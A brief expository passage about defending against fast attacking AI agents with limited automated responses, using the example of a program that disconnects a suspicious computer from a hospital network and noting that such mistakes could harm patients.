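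Speed is the main difficulty, because a person who has to approve every response can't keep up with an attacking agent. Defenses could respond automatically without being very powerful. For example, a program that disconnects a suspicious computer from a hospital's network doesn't need the ability to attack anyone. But its mistakes could hurt patients, so the hospital would need a way to keep working while the computer was disconnected.
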